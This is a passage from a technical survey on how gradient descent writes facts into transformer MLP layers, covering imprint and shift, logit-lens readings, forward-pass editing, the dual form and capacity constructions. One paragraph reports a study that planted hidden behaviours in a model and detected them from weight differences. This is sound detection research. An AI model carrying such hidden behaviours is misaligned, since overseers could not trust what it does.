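and its derivative with respect to a score is *p*ₜ − 1 for the target and *p*ₖ for every other token. The scores come from multiplying the final hidden state by the output matrix *D*, which has one column per token, the token's output embedding *e*ₖ. The error vector at the final hidden state is therefore

$$g = (p_t - 1)\,e_t + \sum_{k \neq t} p_k\, e_k.$$

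This gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, in which only the target has a negative weight. If the target is "Paris" and the model gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.6, "Argentina" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it adds 0.9 times the embedding of "Paris" and subtracts 0.6 times that of "Barcelona" and 0.3 times that of "Argentina".

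Katz and colleagues describe this vector as dominated by the target. The words' weights in the vector always add up to zero, so this description is most accurate when the model spreads its probability over many words and each wrong word gets only a small negative weight. If the model is almost certain of one wrong word, the step subtracts nearly as much of that word as it adds of the target.

The weights also make the size of the update depend on how wrong the prediction was. When the target has a probability of 0.99, its weight is only −0.01 and the step changes almost nothing. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German definite articles in language models, uses GRADIEND, a method that trains a small network to compress a gradient into a single number and decode that number into a direction for changing the model's weights. The models often predicted the right article so confidently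 that its gradient was near zero, which made the training unstable. The study therefore fed the network the gradients for other articles, which the models had given lower probabilities.

Without normalisation, *g* is also the error vector of the last MLP layer, because that layer adds its output directly to the final hidden state. Earlier layers add to the same residual stream, so at the last position each one's error vector is *g* plus terms for the effect its output has through the attention and MLP layers above it.

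In this setup, earlier positions have no loss of their own, so errors reach them only through attention. No attention layer follows the last MLP layer, so their error vectors there are zero and the gradient has rank one. This exception disappears in pretraining, where every position has a next token to predict. The error vector at "Messi", for example, then contains the embedding of "plays".

### Imprint and shift

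Applying the outer product to both matrices of an MLP layer shows what happens to each neuron. Let neuron *j* have key *k*ⱼ, value *v*ⱼ and, at position *i*, the activation *a*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*x*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ). The input to the second matrix is the list of activations, so the value changes by multiples of the layer's error vectors:

$$v_j \leftarrow v_j - \eta \sum_i a_{ij}\, \delta_i$$

The first matrix has the hidden states as its inputs. The error at a single neuron is the dot product of the layer's error vector with the neuron's value, times the slope of *f*, and the key changes by multiples of the inputs:

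$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \eta \sum_i \varepsilon_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} = f'(x_i \cdot k_j)\,(\delta_i \cdot v_j)$$

Katz and colleagues call the change to the keys "imprint" because it leaves copies of the layer's inputs in the first matrix. They call the change to the values "shift" because it moves the second matrix's output towards the target.

The sign of an imprint depends on whether the neuron's value points towards the target. If it does, the error *ε* is negative (assuming *f* slopes upwards), so the step adds the input to the key and the neuron responds more strongly to similar inputs. If the value points away, the step subtracts the input and the neuron responds less strongly.

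If the layer processes the same single input again with the activation held fixed, the shift in a neuron's value changes the neuron's contribution to the output by −*ηa*²*δ*. Because *a*² can't be negative, this change has the same direction whether the activation is positive or negative. GPT-2's activation function, for example, lets activations fall slightly below zero. When a neuron's activation is negative, the gradient step subtracts the target's embedding from its value, but multiplying by the negative activation turns that subtraction into a push towards the target.

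These results, like the sum over neurons they follow from, are algebraic, so they hold even for an untrained model or a nonsensical target. They describe how a step changes the weights, but they don't show that the change counts as knowledge. They also apply to gated layers, where the gate and up matrices have the same input, as Katz and colleagues point out for Llama. A step therefore adds scaled copies of that input to both matrices, with different scaling in each.

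### One neuron, worked through

Suppose, for example, that a neuron in a ReLU layer has key (0.5, 0) and value (0.2, 0.1). The input is (1, 2), the layer's error vector is (0, −0.8) and the learning rate is 0.1. Because the error vector's second entry is negative, the loss falls when the second entry of the output rises, so the second axis is the direction of the target.

The dot product of the input and the key is 0.5, which is positive, so the activation is 0.5 and the slope of ReLU is 1. The error at the neuron is (0, −0.8) · (0.2, 0.1) = −0.08. The step therefore adds to the key the input multiplied by 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, and adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the second entry of the value.

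| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Key | (0.5, 0) | (0.508, 0.016) |
| Value | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.14) |
| Activation for the input (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Output in the target direction | 0.05 | 0.0756 |

The output would have been 0.07 with only the value updated and 0.054 with only the key updated, so most of the gain here comes from the shift in the value. The imprint on the key would contribute more in a neuron with a longer value.

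The gradient step also changes the layer's output for other inputs. For (2, 1), the activation rises from 1.0 to 1.032. This increase is four-fifths of the training input's 0.04, because the effect of an imprint on an input is proportional to that input's dot product with the training input. The dot product is 4 for (2, 1) and 5 for the training input itself. The output in the target direction rises from 0.1 to about 0.144, a larger gain than for the training input, because (2, 1) activates the neuron more strongly.

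The imprint does not affect an input at right angles to (1, 2), but the shift sometimes does. The input (2, −1) still has an activation of 1.0 after the step, but its output rises from 0.1 to 0.14. For (−2, 1), also at right angles, the neuron is inactive before and after the step, so the output stays at zero. A step therefore changes the model's response to every input that activates the neurons it wrote to, even if the input is unrelated to the fact.

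A ReLU neuron that is inactive for the training input gets no update from it, because its activation and the slope of ReLU are both zero, so new information goes into neurons that were already active. In the model Geva and colleagues examined in 2020, roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons in each layer are active for a typical input. The form of the gradient alone doesn't explain why a fact would later depend on only a few neurons, like the handful that Dai and colleagues found for each fact in BERT.

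### What the gradients of real models contain

Katz and colleagues drew 100 random prompts with new target words from CounterFact and ran one backward pass for each in several sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 2 7B, using plain gradient descent without batches. Outside the last layer, the rank of the gradient for the MLP's first matrix equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time and was otherwise one or two lower. In the last layer, the rank was one.

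The upper bound is a theorem, so the measurement adds only that a prompt's vectors are nearly always linearly independent. Rank also counts short vectors the same as long ones, and most of the error vectors had lengths close to zero. When the team examined individual neurons, the tokens they read from each neuron's change matched only one or two of the vectors. A six-token prompt may therefore write only two things into a layer, even when the update has rank six.

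In the Messi example, GPT-2 medium completes the prompt with "Barcelona", and the edit's target is "Paris". The table gives logit lens readings for layer 14 of 24. It lists the top tokens for the inputs, which the step copies into the keys. It lists the bottom tokens for the error vectors, because gradient descent subtracts these vectors and so promotes the tokens that rank last. "Paris" can appear twice because the vocabulary has several versions of the word.

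| Token | Top tokens of the input (imprint) | Length of the error vector | Bottom tokens of the error vector (shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | comma, the | 0.029 | Paris, Paris, ienne |
| ion | fall, fish, wood | 0.035 | France, ée, É |
| el | Cruz, McC, Esp | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | Jr, Junior, Sr | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | football, golf, alongside | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
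| for | Team, team, a | 0.165 | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen |

At "for", the step writes a vector that the logit lens decodes as "Team" into the keys and one that it decodes as "Paris" into the values. This is close to a rule to produce "Paris" when the context calls for a team. The hidden state at "for" may well identify Messi too, but the logit lens would not show this, because it shows only what a vector has in common with output embeddings.

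The row for "Messi" fits the account less well. Its error vector is as long as the one at "for", but its bottom tokens are fragments with no apparent link to Paris. A large part of what this step writes into the layer therefore can't be recognized as the target.

The change was very uneven across the 4,096 neurons of this layer's second matrix. The largest gradient for a neuron had length 1.212, the next two 0.352 and 0.297, and those in the middle of the range about 0.033. The large changes added "Paris" to the neurons' values, while many of the mid-sized ones subtracted it, as expected for neurons with slightly negative activations.

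Across the 100 prompts, the error vector at the last token ranked the target among the least likely tokens in nearly every layer of every model. This was almost inevitable near the top of the model, where the error vector is a sum of embeddings with the target's subtracted. The target's low rank in much lower layers is more informative, because by then the error had passed back through many layers. The pattern faded only in the first few layers.

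The lens also shows what the step removes. In Llama 2 7B, an edit of "Eddy Cue is employed by" from "Apple" to "BBC" gave last-token error vectors with "Apple" at the top in many layers and "BBC" third from the bottom. But most of the 100 edits didn't replace a fact, because the model's top answer was wrong in about 84% of cases. The wrong answer was usually a function word like "a" or "the", so the step mainly made that word less likely. The team repeated the analysis with 50 prompts that the models answered correctly, and found a difference only in the rank of the model's answer in the inputs to the first matrix.

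### Where in the model the step writes most

To map the updates across the model, Katz and colleagues averaged the lengths of the error vectors in GPT-2 XL for each layer and part of the prompt. The vectors were longest at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last token of the prompt around the second quarter of the layers. Elsewhere they were close to zero.

The size of an update depends on the length of the input as well as the length of the error vector. For the first matrix, differences in update size probably come mostly from the error vectors. In the Messi example, the input lengths ranged only from 6.6 to 9.5, while the longest error vector was more than six times as long as the shortest.

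The area at the subject resembles the peak that Meng and colleagues found at the subject's last token using causal tracing in the same model. Katz and colleagues suggest that updates there change the information that attention later carries from the subject to the end of the prompt. This is plausible, but the two maps measure different things. Causal tracing finds states that carry information the model uses for its current answer. A long error vector shows that a small change to a layer's output at that position would change the loss a lot, which can be true even if the model has never stored anything about the subject there.

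The map is direct evidence of which weights training changes. Even a single step on one prompt writes to many layers, at two parts of the sentence. ROME instead calculates one change to one matrix, so it poorly represents how a gradient step teaches a model the same fact.

### An edit that skips the backward pass

If the main thing a step writes into the second matrix is the target's embedding, it should be possible to write it there directly. Katz and colleagues tested this with a method they call "forward pass shifting". They run the prompt once, record the list of activations *a* at the last token in a chosen layer, and add the outer product of that list and the target's output embedding to the layer's second matrix:

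$$W_2 \leftarrow W_2 + \eta\, a^{\top} e_t$$

This approximation omits the true gradient's terms for all other positions, all other vocabulary tokens and the layers above. It also fixes the target token's weight at 1, whatever probability the model already assigns it.

They tried it on 1,000 CounterFact samples with GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time, in layer 35 with *η* = 0.24. An edit counts as successful here only if the new object's first token becomes the model's most likely next token. This is stricter than checking whether the new object is more likely than the old one, so ROME's score on paraphrases is lower than in the test by Meng and colleagues. MEND trains a separate network to turn gradients into edits. The last column gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

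| Method | Edit succeeds (%) | Succeeds on paraphrases (%) | Neighbours correct (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 |
| Fine-tuning layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shifting | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |

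The shortcut matches ROME on the edited prompt but falls well behind on paraphrases. It also does more damage to neighbouring subjects, almost halving accuracy on them by this strict measure, from 11.2% in the unedited model to 6.0%. Perplexity hardly changes after the shortcut edit. ROME's average perplexity is much higher, probably because of a few badly failed edits, since its results vary widely. The shortcut's figures slightly overstate its performance because Katz and colleagues chose the layer and learning rate that did best on this benchmark.

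Comparing this edit with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer is more informative about gradients than comparing it with ROME. The edit, a single outer product with the target's embedding, scores nearly the same as fine-tuning on all three editing tests, including the same weakness with neighbours. It therefore reproduces most of what gradient descent achieves in this matrix.

Katz and colleagues argue that the edit damages neighbours because similar prompts share activation patterns. In the worked neuron, the shift likewise affected inputs unrelated to the training input. ROME avoids some of this damage by correcting for activations common in ordinary text, and by writing at the subject instead of at the end of the prompt. By the end of "Lionel Messi plays for", many of the active neurons may respond to any sentence about a player's club. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind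 of test can fail to distinguish an edited fact from a shifted output, and they offer their method as a case study rather than a rival to existing editors.

Several systems from 2026 use the same kind of write to adapt a model to a long text while it processes that text. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) freezes the gate and up matrices of gated MLP layers and updates only the down matrix, chunk by chunk. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), this method's loss is the negative inner product of the layer's output and a target vector, which can represent the next token. For a list of activations *a* and a target vector *u*, the loss is −(*aW*₂) · *u* and its gradient with respect to *W*₂ is −*a*ᵀ*u*. A step against the gradient adds *ηa*ᵀ*u*, which is the forward-pass edit with *u* in place of the embedding.

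*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) puts a small extra matrix into selected MLP layers instead. It takes one gradient step per pair of vectors, and its target is the model's own hidden state at the next position. With the inner-product loss, the push towards the target never weakens as the prediction improves, because the formula contains no probability. In pretraining, the factor *p* − 1 weakens the push as *p* approaches 1. These systems therefore use the same form of gradient write but don't reproduce how a model first learns a fact.

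### Reading the error vectors of early layers

In the first few layers, the target becomes harder to see with the logit lens. Katz and colleagues attribute this partly to the vectors' small norms, which are easy to correct for. The lens decodes any vector with a very small norm much as it decodes the zero vector, with a comma, "the" and "and" as the top tokens. When they scaled the vectors to a common norm before applying the lens, more of them became legible. In an edit of "Pikachu is a type of" with the target "music", "music" then appeared at many more positions and layers.

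The other cause is the lens's assumption that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to match the output matrix. They use a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced. It measures how a small change to the hidden state at a given layer alters the final hidden states, averages this over many texts and positions, and applies the output matrix to the result. This yields one vector per token at every layer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes such a vector as the direction associated with the model's disposition to produce that token.

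Backpropagation uses the same derivatives, but for one prompt instead of an average. By the chain rule, the error vector at any layer and position is

$$\delta = \sum_k c_k\, \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial z}, \qquad c_t = p_t - 1, \qquad c_k = p_k \ \text{ for } k \neq t,$$

where *z* is the layer's output there and *s*ₖ is token *k*'s score at the end of the prompt. Near the top of the model, the derivative of a score is close to the token's output embedding. Further down it is whatever direction leads to a higher score for the token once the remaining layers have done their work, and the vectors of the Jacobian lens are averages of such directions. The shift in an early layer therefore moves values towards a direction that raises "Paris" in this particular sentence, and that direction may look nothing like the embedding of "Paris". The meaningless fragments in the row for "Messi" may be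 a case of this.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these lenses on the accumulated weight changes of whole fine-tuning runs rather than on single gradients. They planted hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B and measured how high a word naming the behaviour ranked when they read the weight differences as tokens. The plain Jacobian lens gave a better median rank over the layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. A refined version, which averages over clusters of similar hidden states and weights the clusters by how well their readings work, beat the logit lens in all 12. The logit lens therefore misses legible content in weight changes, and Katz and colleagues' readings of early layers probably understate how much of the update relates to the target.

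### Normalisation, attention and ordinary training

The derivation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before it enters a layer. The outer-product formula for the gradient is still exact if *x* stands for the normalised input. But the error vector at the top of a real model is no longer a plain sum of embeddings, because it has passed back through the final normalisation.

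A toy model suggests that the basic structure survives. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a one-layer model that divides each vector by its length. The first step of the analysis covers only one part of the model's training, predicting the second token of a sequence (an attribute) from the first (one of *N* subjects). Starting from a matrix of zeros, one gradient step on that loss gives

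$$W_1 = \sum_{x=1}^{N} u_{g(x)}\, e_x^{\top} + R,$$

where *W*₁ is the matrix after this first step, *e*ₓ is the embedding of subject *x* and *u* with index *g*(*x*) is the output embedding of its attribute. The entries of the remainder *R* shrink in proportion to 1/*N*. The result is an associative memory, one pair per fact, after a single step. It has one matrix and no neurons, however, so it says nothing about how a step divides the work between keys and values.

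*Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) applies the same analysis to attention layers, which the gradient step also updates. The gradients of their matrices are sums of outer products too. If an attention layer's final matrix receives the same input *x* again after a step on one token, its output has moved by −*η*‖*x*‖²*δ*. For the matrices that determine how strongly one position attends to another, backpropagation computes a table with one number per pair of positions, which shows where the step will strengthen or weaken attention.

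Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", with "Florence" as the target, and examined the attention head with the largest such numbers out of 1,200. The gradient step would strengthen that head's attention to "Italy" and weaken its attention to "France". With the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" and the target "tomato", a head in GPT-2 small would learn to attend from "of" back to "tomato". That answer is already in the prompt, so an MLP layer doesn't need to store anything for it.

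Katz and colleagues left attention out of their analysis because of a growing consensus that models store information mainly in MLP layers, so their results don't independently support that consensus. The results show what a gradient step writes into the MLP layers, but not what share of the learning happens there.

The claim that an update moves the output towards the target also assumes that the layer receives the same inputs again. A real step changes all layers at once, so later layers get slightly different inputs the next time the model processes the prompt. This matters little if the learning rate is small enough, but changing the model's answer in one step requires a large learning rate.

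The experiments on single edits also use fixed embeddings and plain gradient descent, while pretraining updates all the weights, including the embeddings, combines millions of tokens in each step and accumulates many steps. The optimiser alone can prevent a step from adding a copy of the input to the key. In the worked neuron, Adam's first step would change both entries of the key by the same amount, even though the input is (1, 2).

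## Mathematical models of storage over many updates

One gradient step adds a sum of outer products to each MLP matrix, and pretraining can take over a million steps. Under plain gradient descent these updates add up, so an exact formula relates the output of a trained matrix to every training token. The formula is far too long to evaluate for a large model. Theorists have made more progress on narrower questions, such as what the first few steps store and how many facts an MLP layer could hold.

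### The dual form

Let *x*₁ to *x*_T be all the inputs that a matrix *W* received during training, one for each token of each batch, and let *δ*₁ to *δ*_T be the error vectors at its output. Adding up the updates gives

$$W_T = W_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, x_t^{\top}\delta_t,$$

where *W*₀ holds the starting weights and *η*ₜ is the learning rate at that point, divided by the number of tokens in the batch if the loss is an average. A new input *x* therefore produces

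$$xW_T = xW_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\,(x \cdot x_t)\,\delta_t.$$

For any input, the trained matrix returns its initial output plus a weighted sum of all past error vectors with their signs reversed. The weight on each error vector is the dot product of its training input and the current input. This is called the dual form of the matrix. Mathematicians have known the idea since the 1960s, and Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber applied it to the matrices inside deep networks in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. They point out that the sum has the same form as attention without the softmax, taken over all the training inputs.

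Suppose a matrix starts at zero, and training writes (1, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the input (0.6, 0.8). For the input (1, 0), the matrix returns 1 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 1) = (1, 0.6). The first entry is larger, as it should be. If training writes the second pair two more times, the result is (1, 1.8), and the second entry is now larger even though the first pair's contribution hasn't changed.

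Irie and colleagues explain forgetting this way. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits for 3,000 steps and then on pictures of clothes for another 3,000, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The sums still contained every term from the digits. Removing the clothing terms would have restored the earlier network exactly, but with them present, images of digits also matched many of the clothes. In one case the network classified a clear "1" as a "3", which was the label for dresses in the clothing task.

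They also tested whether the dot products are related to the network's decisions. For a network trained only on digits, they took the dot products of a test image with all 384,000 training inputs (counting repeats) and summed them by class. When the network classified an image correctly, the right class had the largest total 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. Single training images were less reliable, and some of the best matches for a 6 were zeros. These totals leave out the error vectors, which are half of the formula.

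The text experiment was limited to a small recurrent network. The best matches for a test passage about an ironclad warship were training passages about other warships, and did not include a similarly built sentence about the singer Nina Simone. A few selected examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the matrix compares contexts as well as words.

The dual form is hard to use for a large language model because of its size. One MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B has 89 million weights, but its dual form needs 22,528 numbers (5,120 + 17,408) for every training token. A run as long as Olmo 3's, with 5.93 trillion tokens, would produce about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ numbers, and researchers would have to save them during training because they couldn't recover them from the finished weights.

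### Non-linear layers and shifting inputs

The dual form is exact for each matrix in a deep network but not for an MLP layer as a whole, because the function *f* comes between the matrices. Suppose a ReLU neuron starts with a dot product of −1 for some input, and two training texts each add 0.6. Together they raise it to 0.2, which activates the neuron, but either text alone would have raised it only to −0.4, leaving the neuron inactive. There is no single right way to divide the neuron's output between the two texts, and every further layer adds to the problem.

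The inputs to a matrix in the middle of a model also shift during training, because the layers below it compute those inputs and their weights are changing too. Suppose the model was trained on "Paris is located in France" early on, and the matrix received the input *x*ₜ at "Paris". By the end of training, the same sentence produces a different input, which may have only a small dot product with *x*ₜ. The old term is still in the sum, but the same sentence may no longer retrieve it.

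Similarly, each error vector depended on the model's mistake and the state of the layers above at the time of that update, so nobody can calculate the terms from the training texts without running the training.

Standard training recipes also change the sum. Many use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so old terms fade and the information they stored is gradually lost. Adam changes the sum more drastically, because its steps are no longer sums of the original outer products.

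### Weights at the start of training

These difficulties are smallest at the start of training, when the model has barely changed. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, used this to write the early weights of a language model as explicit functions of word statistics. Their model has attention layers, a residual stream and information about word order, but no MLP layers. It gives each token of the vocabulary its own coordinate, and all its weights train together. One precursor they cite, by Tian and colleagues (2023), analyzed how a transformer learns which tokens occur together. It used a simpler architecture, without the mask that prevents each position from attending to later ones.

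The method expands the gradient into a series and keeps only the leading term, which dominates while the weights are small. The output matrix is the easiest case. An untrained model gives each of the |*V*| tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/|*V*|. At each training position, a gradient step therefore raises the score of the actual next token in proportion to 1 − 1/|*V*| and lowers every other score in proportion to 1/|*V*|. Averaging over the training text gives an update to the weight from token *i* to token *j* in proportion to

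$$B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|},$$

where *P*(*i*) is the frequency of *i* and *P*(*j* | *i*) is how often *j* comes directly after it. After *s* steps the output matrix is close to *sηB*.

*B* is one of three basis functions from which Im and colleagues build all the other weights. The examples in the table come from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

| Basis function | High for two words if | Examples |
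|---|---|---|
| Bigram mapping, *B* | one often comes directly after the other | red: ball, car, truck |
| Interchangeability mapping, *B*ᵀ*B* | both tend to follow the same words | happy: sad, scared, proud |
| Context mapping, *Φ* | one often appears somewhere before the other | fish: pond, lake, boat |

In each attention layer, the value matrix determines what information attention copies, and its leading term combines the context and bigram mappings. A more complicated combination, which includes interchangeability, determines where each position attends. These weights start more slowly than the output matrix, whose leading term grows in proportion to *s*. The leading term of the value matrix grows roughly in proportion to *s*², and that of the attention pattern eventually to *s*⁴. The value matrix has almost no gradient until the output matrix has moved away from zero, and the attention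 pattern has almost none until both matrices have.

The theorem guarantees this approximation for only about five steps in Im and colleagues' main experiment, which used three layers, texts of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005. In practice, the approximation lasted far longer. They trained the model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and compared its weights with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices have the same direction, whatever their magnitude. Over 100 passes through the data, the similarity never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

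By then the loss in the faster run had fallen from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. At that loss the model assigned the right word a probability of about one in 210, so even this model was still early in learning.

Im and colleagues also tested checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, which has MLP layers, unlike the model in their first experiment, and so gives better evidence about what training writes into them. They couldn't read word associations directly from its weights, so they fed it one token at a time and compared the similarities between the resulting hidden states with those their theory predicts. The agreement was very strong early in training and then faded, beginning in the lower layers. Leaving out a layer's MLP output made little difference except in the first layer. Im and colleagues suggest that MLP layers may at first do much the same as the value matrices.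 The test is weak support for this, since it shows only that the MLP output mostly preserves the similarities between tokens.

Word statistics also fall short of facts. The context mapping links "Paris" and "France" because they occur in the same texts, but it doesn't represent how the two are related, so it can't distinguish being in France from being its capital.

### How many facts an MLP layer can hold

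Other theorists skip training and construct the weights directly. They represent each fact as an input vector (the key) for the subject and relation and an output vector (the value) for the object. The layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right object's value than with any other object's.

There are *F*^*F* ways to assign one of *F* objects to each of *F* subjects, so recording one assignment takes *F* log₂ *F* bits, or about 20 million bits for a million facts. If each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits, the number of weights in any design must grow at least in proportion to *F* log *F*.

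The simplest memory is a single matrix, the sum of the outer products of all the pairs. This sum has the same structure as the one in the dual form, with facts in place of training inputs and error vectors. If the input vectors are orthogonal, the matrix retrieves every object perfectly, but a *d*-dimensional space can hold only *d* such vectors. With more than *d* facts, each retrieval also includes parts of other facts.

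In 2024, Nichani and colleagues published an MLP construction that provably comes within a power of log *F* of the limit. According to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), the construction assumes that the input and output vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, and its guarantee requires a number of weights proportional to *F* log¹² *F*. This exceeds the limit by a factor of log¹¹ *F*, which is over a trillion for a million facts. The construction does much better than its guarantee in practice, but Dugan and colleagues found that it deteriorates when it has to store more facts using vectors of the same length.

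Their own construction uses a gated MLP to turn each input into a short code and a linear map to expand the code into an output vector. To get one entry of the code right for every fact, they fill the gate matrix with random numbers and solve for the up matrix. With the gate fixed, the entry depends linearly on the up weights, so storing *F* facts means solving *F* linear equations, which generally have a solution if there are at least *F* up weights. For 4,000 facts and inputs of length 100, 40 neurons per entry are enough.

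The code can be short because it only has to distinguish the right object from the others, not reproduce the object's vector. A random compression to a length proportional to log *F* does this with high probability if the output vectors are well separated. The total number of weights is then proportional to *F* log *F*.

The construction works for almost any input vectors, but crowded output vectors require longer codes. Dugan and colleagues measure the crowding with a quantity they call decodability, *ρ*, the margin by which the best possible outputs distinguish each object from the others. The best output for an object can differ from the object's own vector. If the vectors for Paris and Rome were (1, 0) and (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) would have a larger dot product with Rome, and the best output for Paris would be (−1, 0). In their experiments, *ρ* accounted for more than 97% of the variation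 in the size of MLP needed for a given set of facts. This held for trained MLPs as well as constructed ones, which suggests that crowding may limit what MLPs can store through training too.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found an even simpler construction. The gate and up matrices are both random, and the second matrix is

$$W_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i^{\top} v_i,$$

where *a*ᵢ is the list of activations for the input of fact *i* and *v*ᵢ is the vector of its object. Each term has the form of the forward-pass edit that Katz and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL, so this memory amounts to one such edit per fact in a layer whose other matrices have learned nothing. "Hebbian" is the usual name for a memory that adds up products in this way.

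The right object's score exceeds that of its closest rival by at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m\,d}},$$

where *m* is the hidden width and *C* a constant. The 1 comes from the fact's own term and the subtraction from interference by all the others. To keep this margin positive, the number of weights, which is proportional to *md*, has to grow only in proportion to *F* log *F*. The formula assumes vectors that point evenly in all directions. Clustered vectors, which are typical of language models, add penalty factors. The count also treats weights as exact numbers, and with limited precision the total number of bits rises by another logarithmic factor.

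The title refers to a more general theorem, which rewrites any MLP as a Hebbian memory after a correction for correlated activations. The stored examples can be almost any sufficiently large set of inputs, including texts the model has never seen. So this theorem, unlike the dual form, gives no information about what happened in training.

### The gap between constructed and trained MLPs

Both teams compared their constructions with small MLPs trained by gradient descent on the same facts. These MLPs learned only random pairs of vectors, and Dugan and colleagues trained theirs for up to 20,000 passes. Garcia and colleagues also tried a version of their construction that fits each matrix by least squares, and the last row of the table gives the gap for that version.

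| Construction | Assumptions about the vectors | Weights for *F* facts, in proportion to | Weights compared with a trained MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | *F* log¹² *F* (guarantee) | Gap widens as facts are added |
| Dugan and colleagues | Almost any inputs, separable outputs | *F* log *F* / *ρ*² | About 20 times as many |
| Garcia and colleagues | Any, with penalties for clustering | *F* log *F*, times penalties | About 6 to 10 times as many |

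A construction proves what weights can store, but not whether training produces such weights. The trained MLPs also needed a number of weights proportional to *F* log *F*, as do language models in controlled experiments. But no design can grow more slowly than this, so any efficient memory will grow at about that rate, whatever its mechanism. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that trained layers work like either construction.

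When Dugan and colleagues kept their two-part structure but trained both parts by gradient descent, the remaining gap shrank from a factor of about 20 to about 4. Fitting the weights to the particular facts therefore accounted for a factor of roughly five. The remaining factor of four suggests that training finds an arrangement outside the two-part structure.

In both new constructions, nearly every neuron contributes to nearly every fact. Garcia and colleagues argue that a memory with separate neurons for each fact uses its weights less efficiently. Efficient storage would therefore look quite different from what Dai and colleagues found in BERT, which was a handful of neurons for each fact, although a trained model may not use all its capacity.

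Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built a memory with three separate neurons for every combination of subject and answer, because this design is easier to analyse. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, it needs 3 million neurons. They froze the memory and trained an attention layer to use it for prompts of the form "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. The attention layer learned a similar pattern when they used a pretrained MLP instead. This makes the constructed memory a reasonable substitute for a pretrained MLP when studying attention, but it doesn't show that the pretrained MLP stores facts in the same way.

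### Swapping whole MLPs

A constructed layer is a good model of a real one only if the rest of a transformer can use it. Dugan and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens that contain one meaningful token, the subject, and end with the matching object. They inserted a constructed MLP into a one-layer transformer, froze it, and trained the transformer around it. Then they swapped in another MLP that stored different facts. The transformer gave the new answers more than 99% of the time, whereas it would have kept giving the old ones if it had memorised the facts in its attention weights.

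This is direct evidence that the facts were stored in the MLP, though the design made that outcome likely. Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections and fixed two of the attention matrices, so attention could do little more than pass on the subject's vector. An ordinary language model has many layers and many other routes for the same information.

The swaps also showed that a transformer can fail to use a fact its MLP stores. Attention passes the MLP a slightly distorted version of the input, and Garcia and colleagues found that the transformer's accuracy stayed below the share of facts stored until the margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues could fit more facts into an MLP by rescaling the output vectors to spread them more evenly, but this made the MLP more sensitive to small changes in its input, and the transformer retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts.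 The least-squares version of the Hebbian construction needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP in isolation, but at most three times as many inside a transformer, so a trained MLP seems to lose part of its advantage when its inputs are noisy.

Garcia and colleagues also used swapping to edit facts. They trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors, then replaced its MLP with one trained on a list in which 10% of the facts had changed. Swapping scored 0.999 on a measure that combines success on edited facts, paraphrases and unedited facts, while AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods, scored 0.550. Perplexity on words that did not state facts rose by only 2%. But swapping requires a complete list of what the old layer stored, and no one has such a list for a pretrained language model's MLP layer.

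### How the optimiser changes what accumulates

The choice of optimiser also affects which associations build up in a matrix. Suppose a matrix has to learn one common and one rare fact, and the negative gradient is 0.9 times the outer product for the common fact plus 0.01 times the one for the rare fact. If both the input and output vectors are (1, 0) for the common fact and (0, 1) for the rare one, the negative gradient is

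$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

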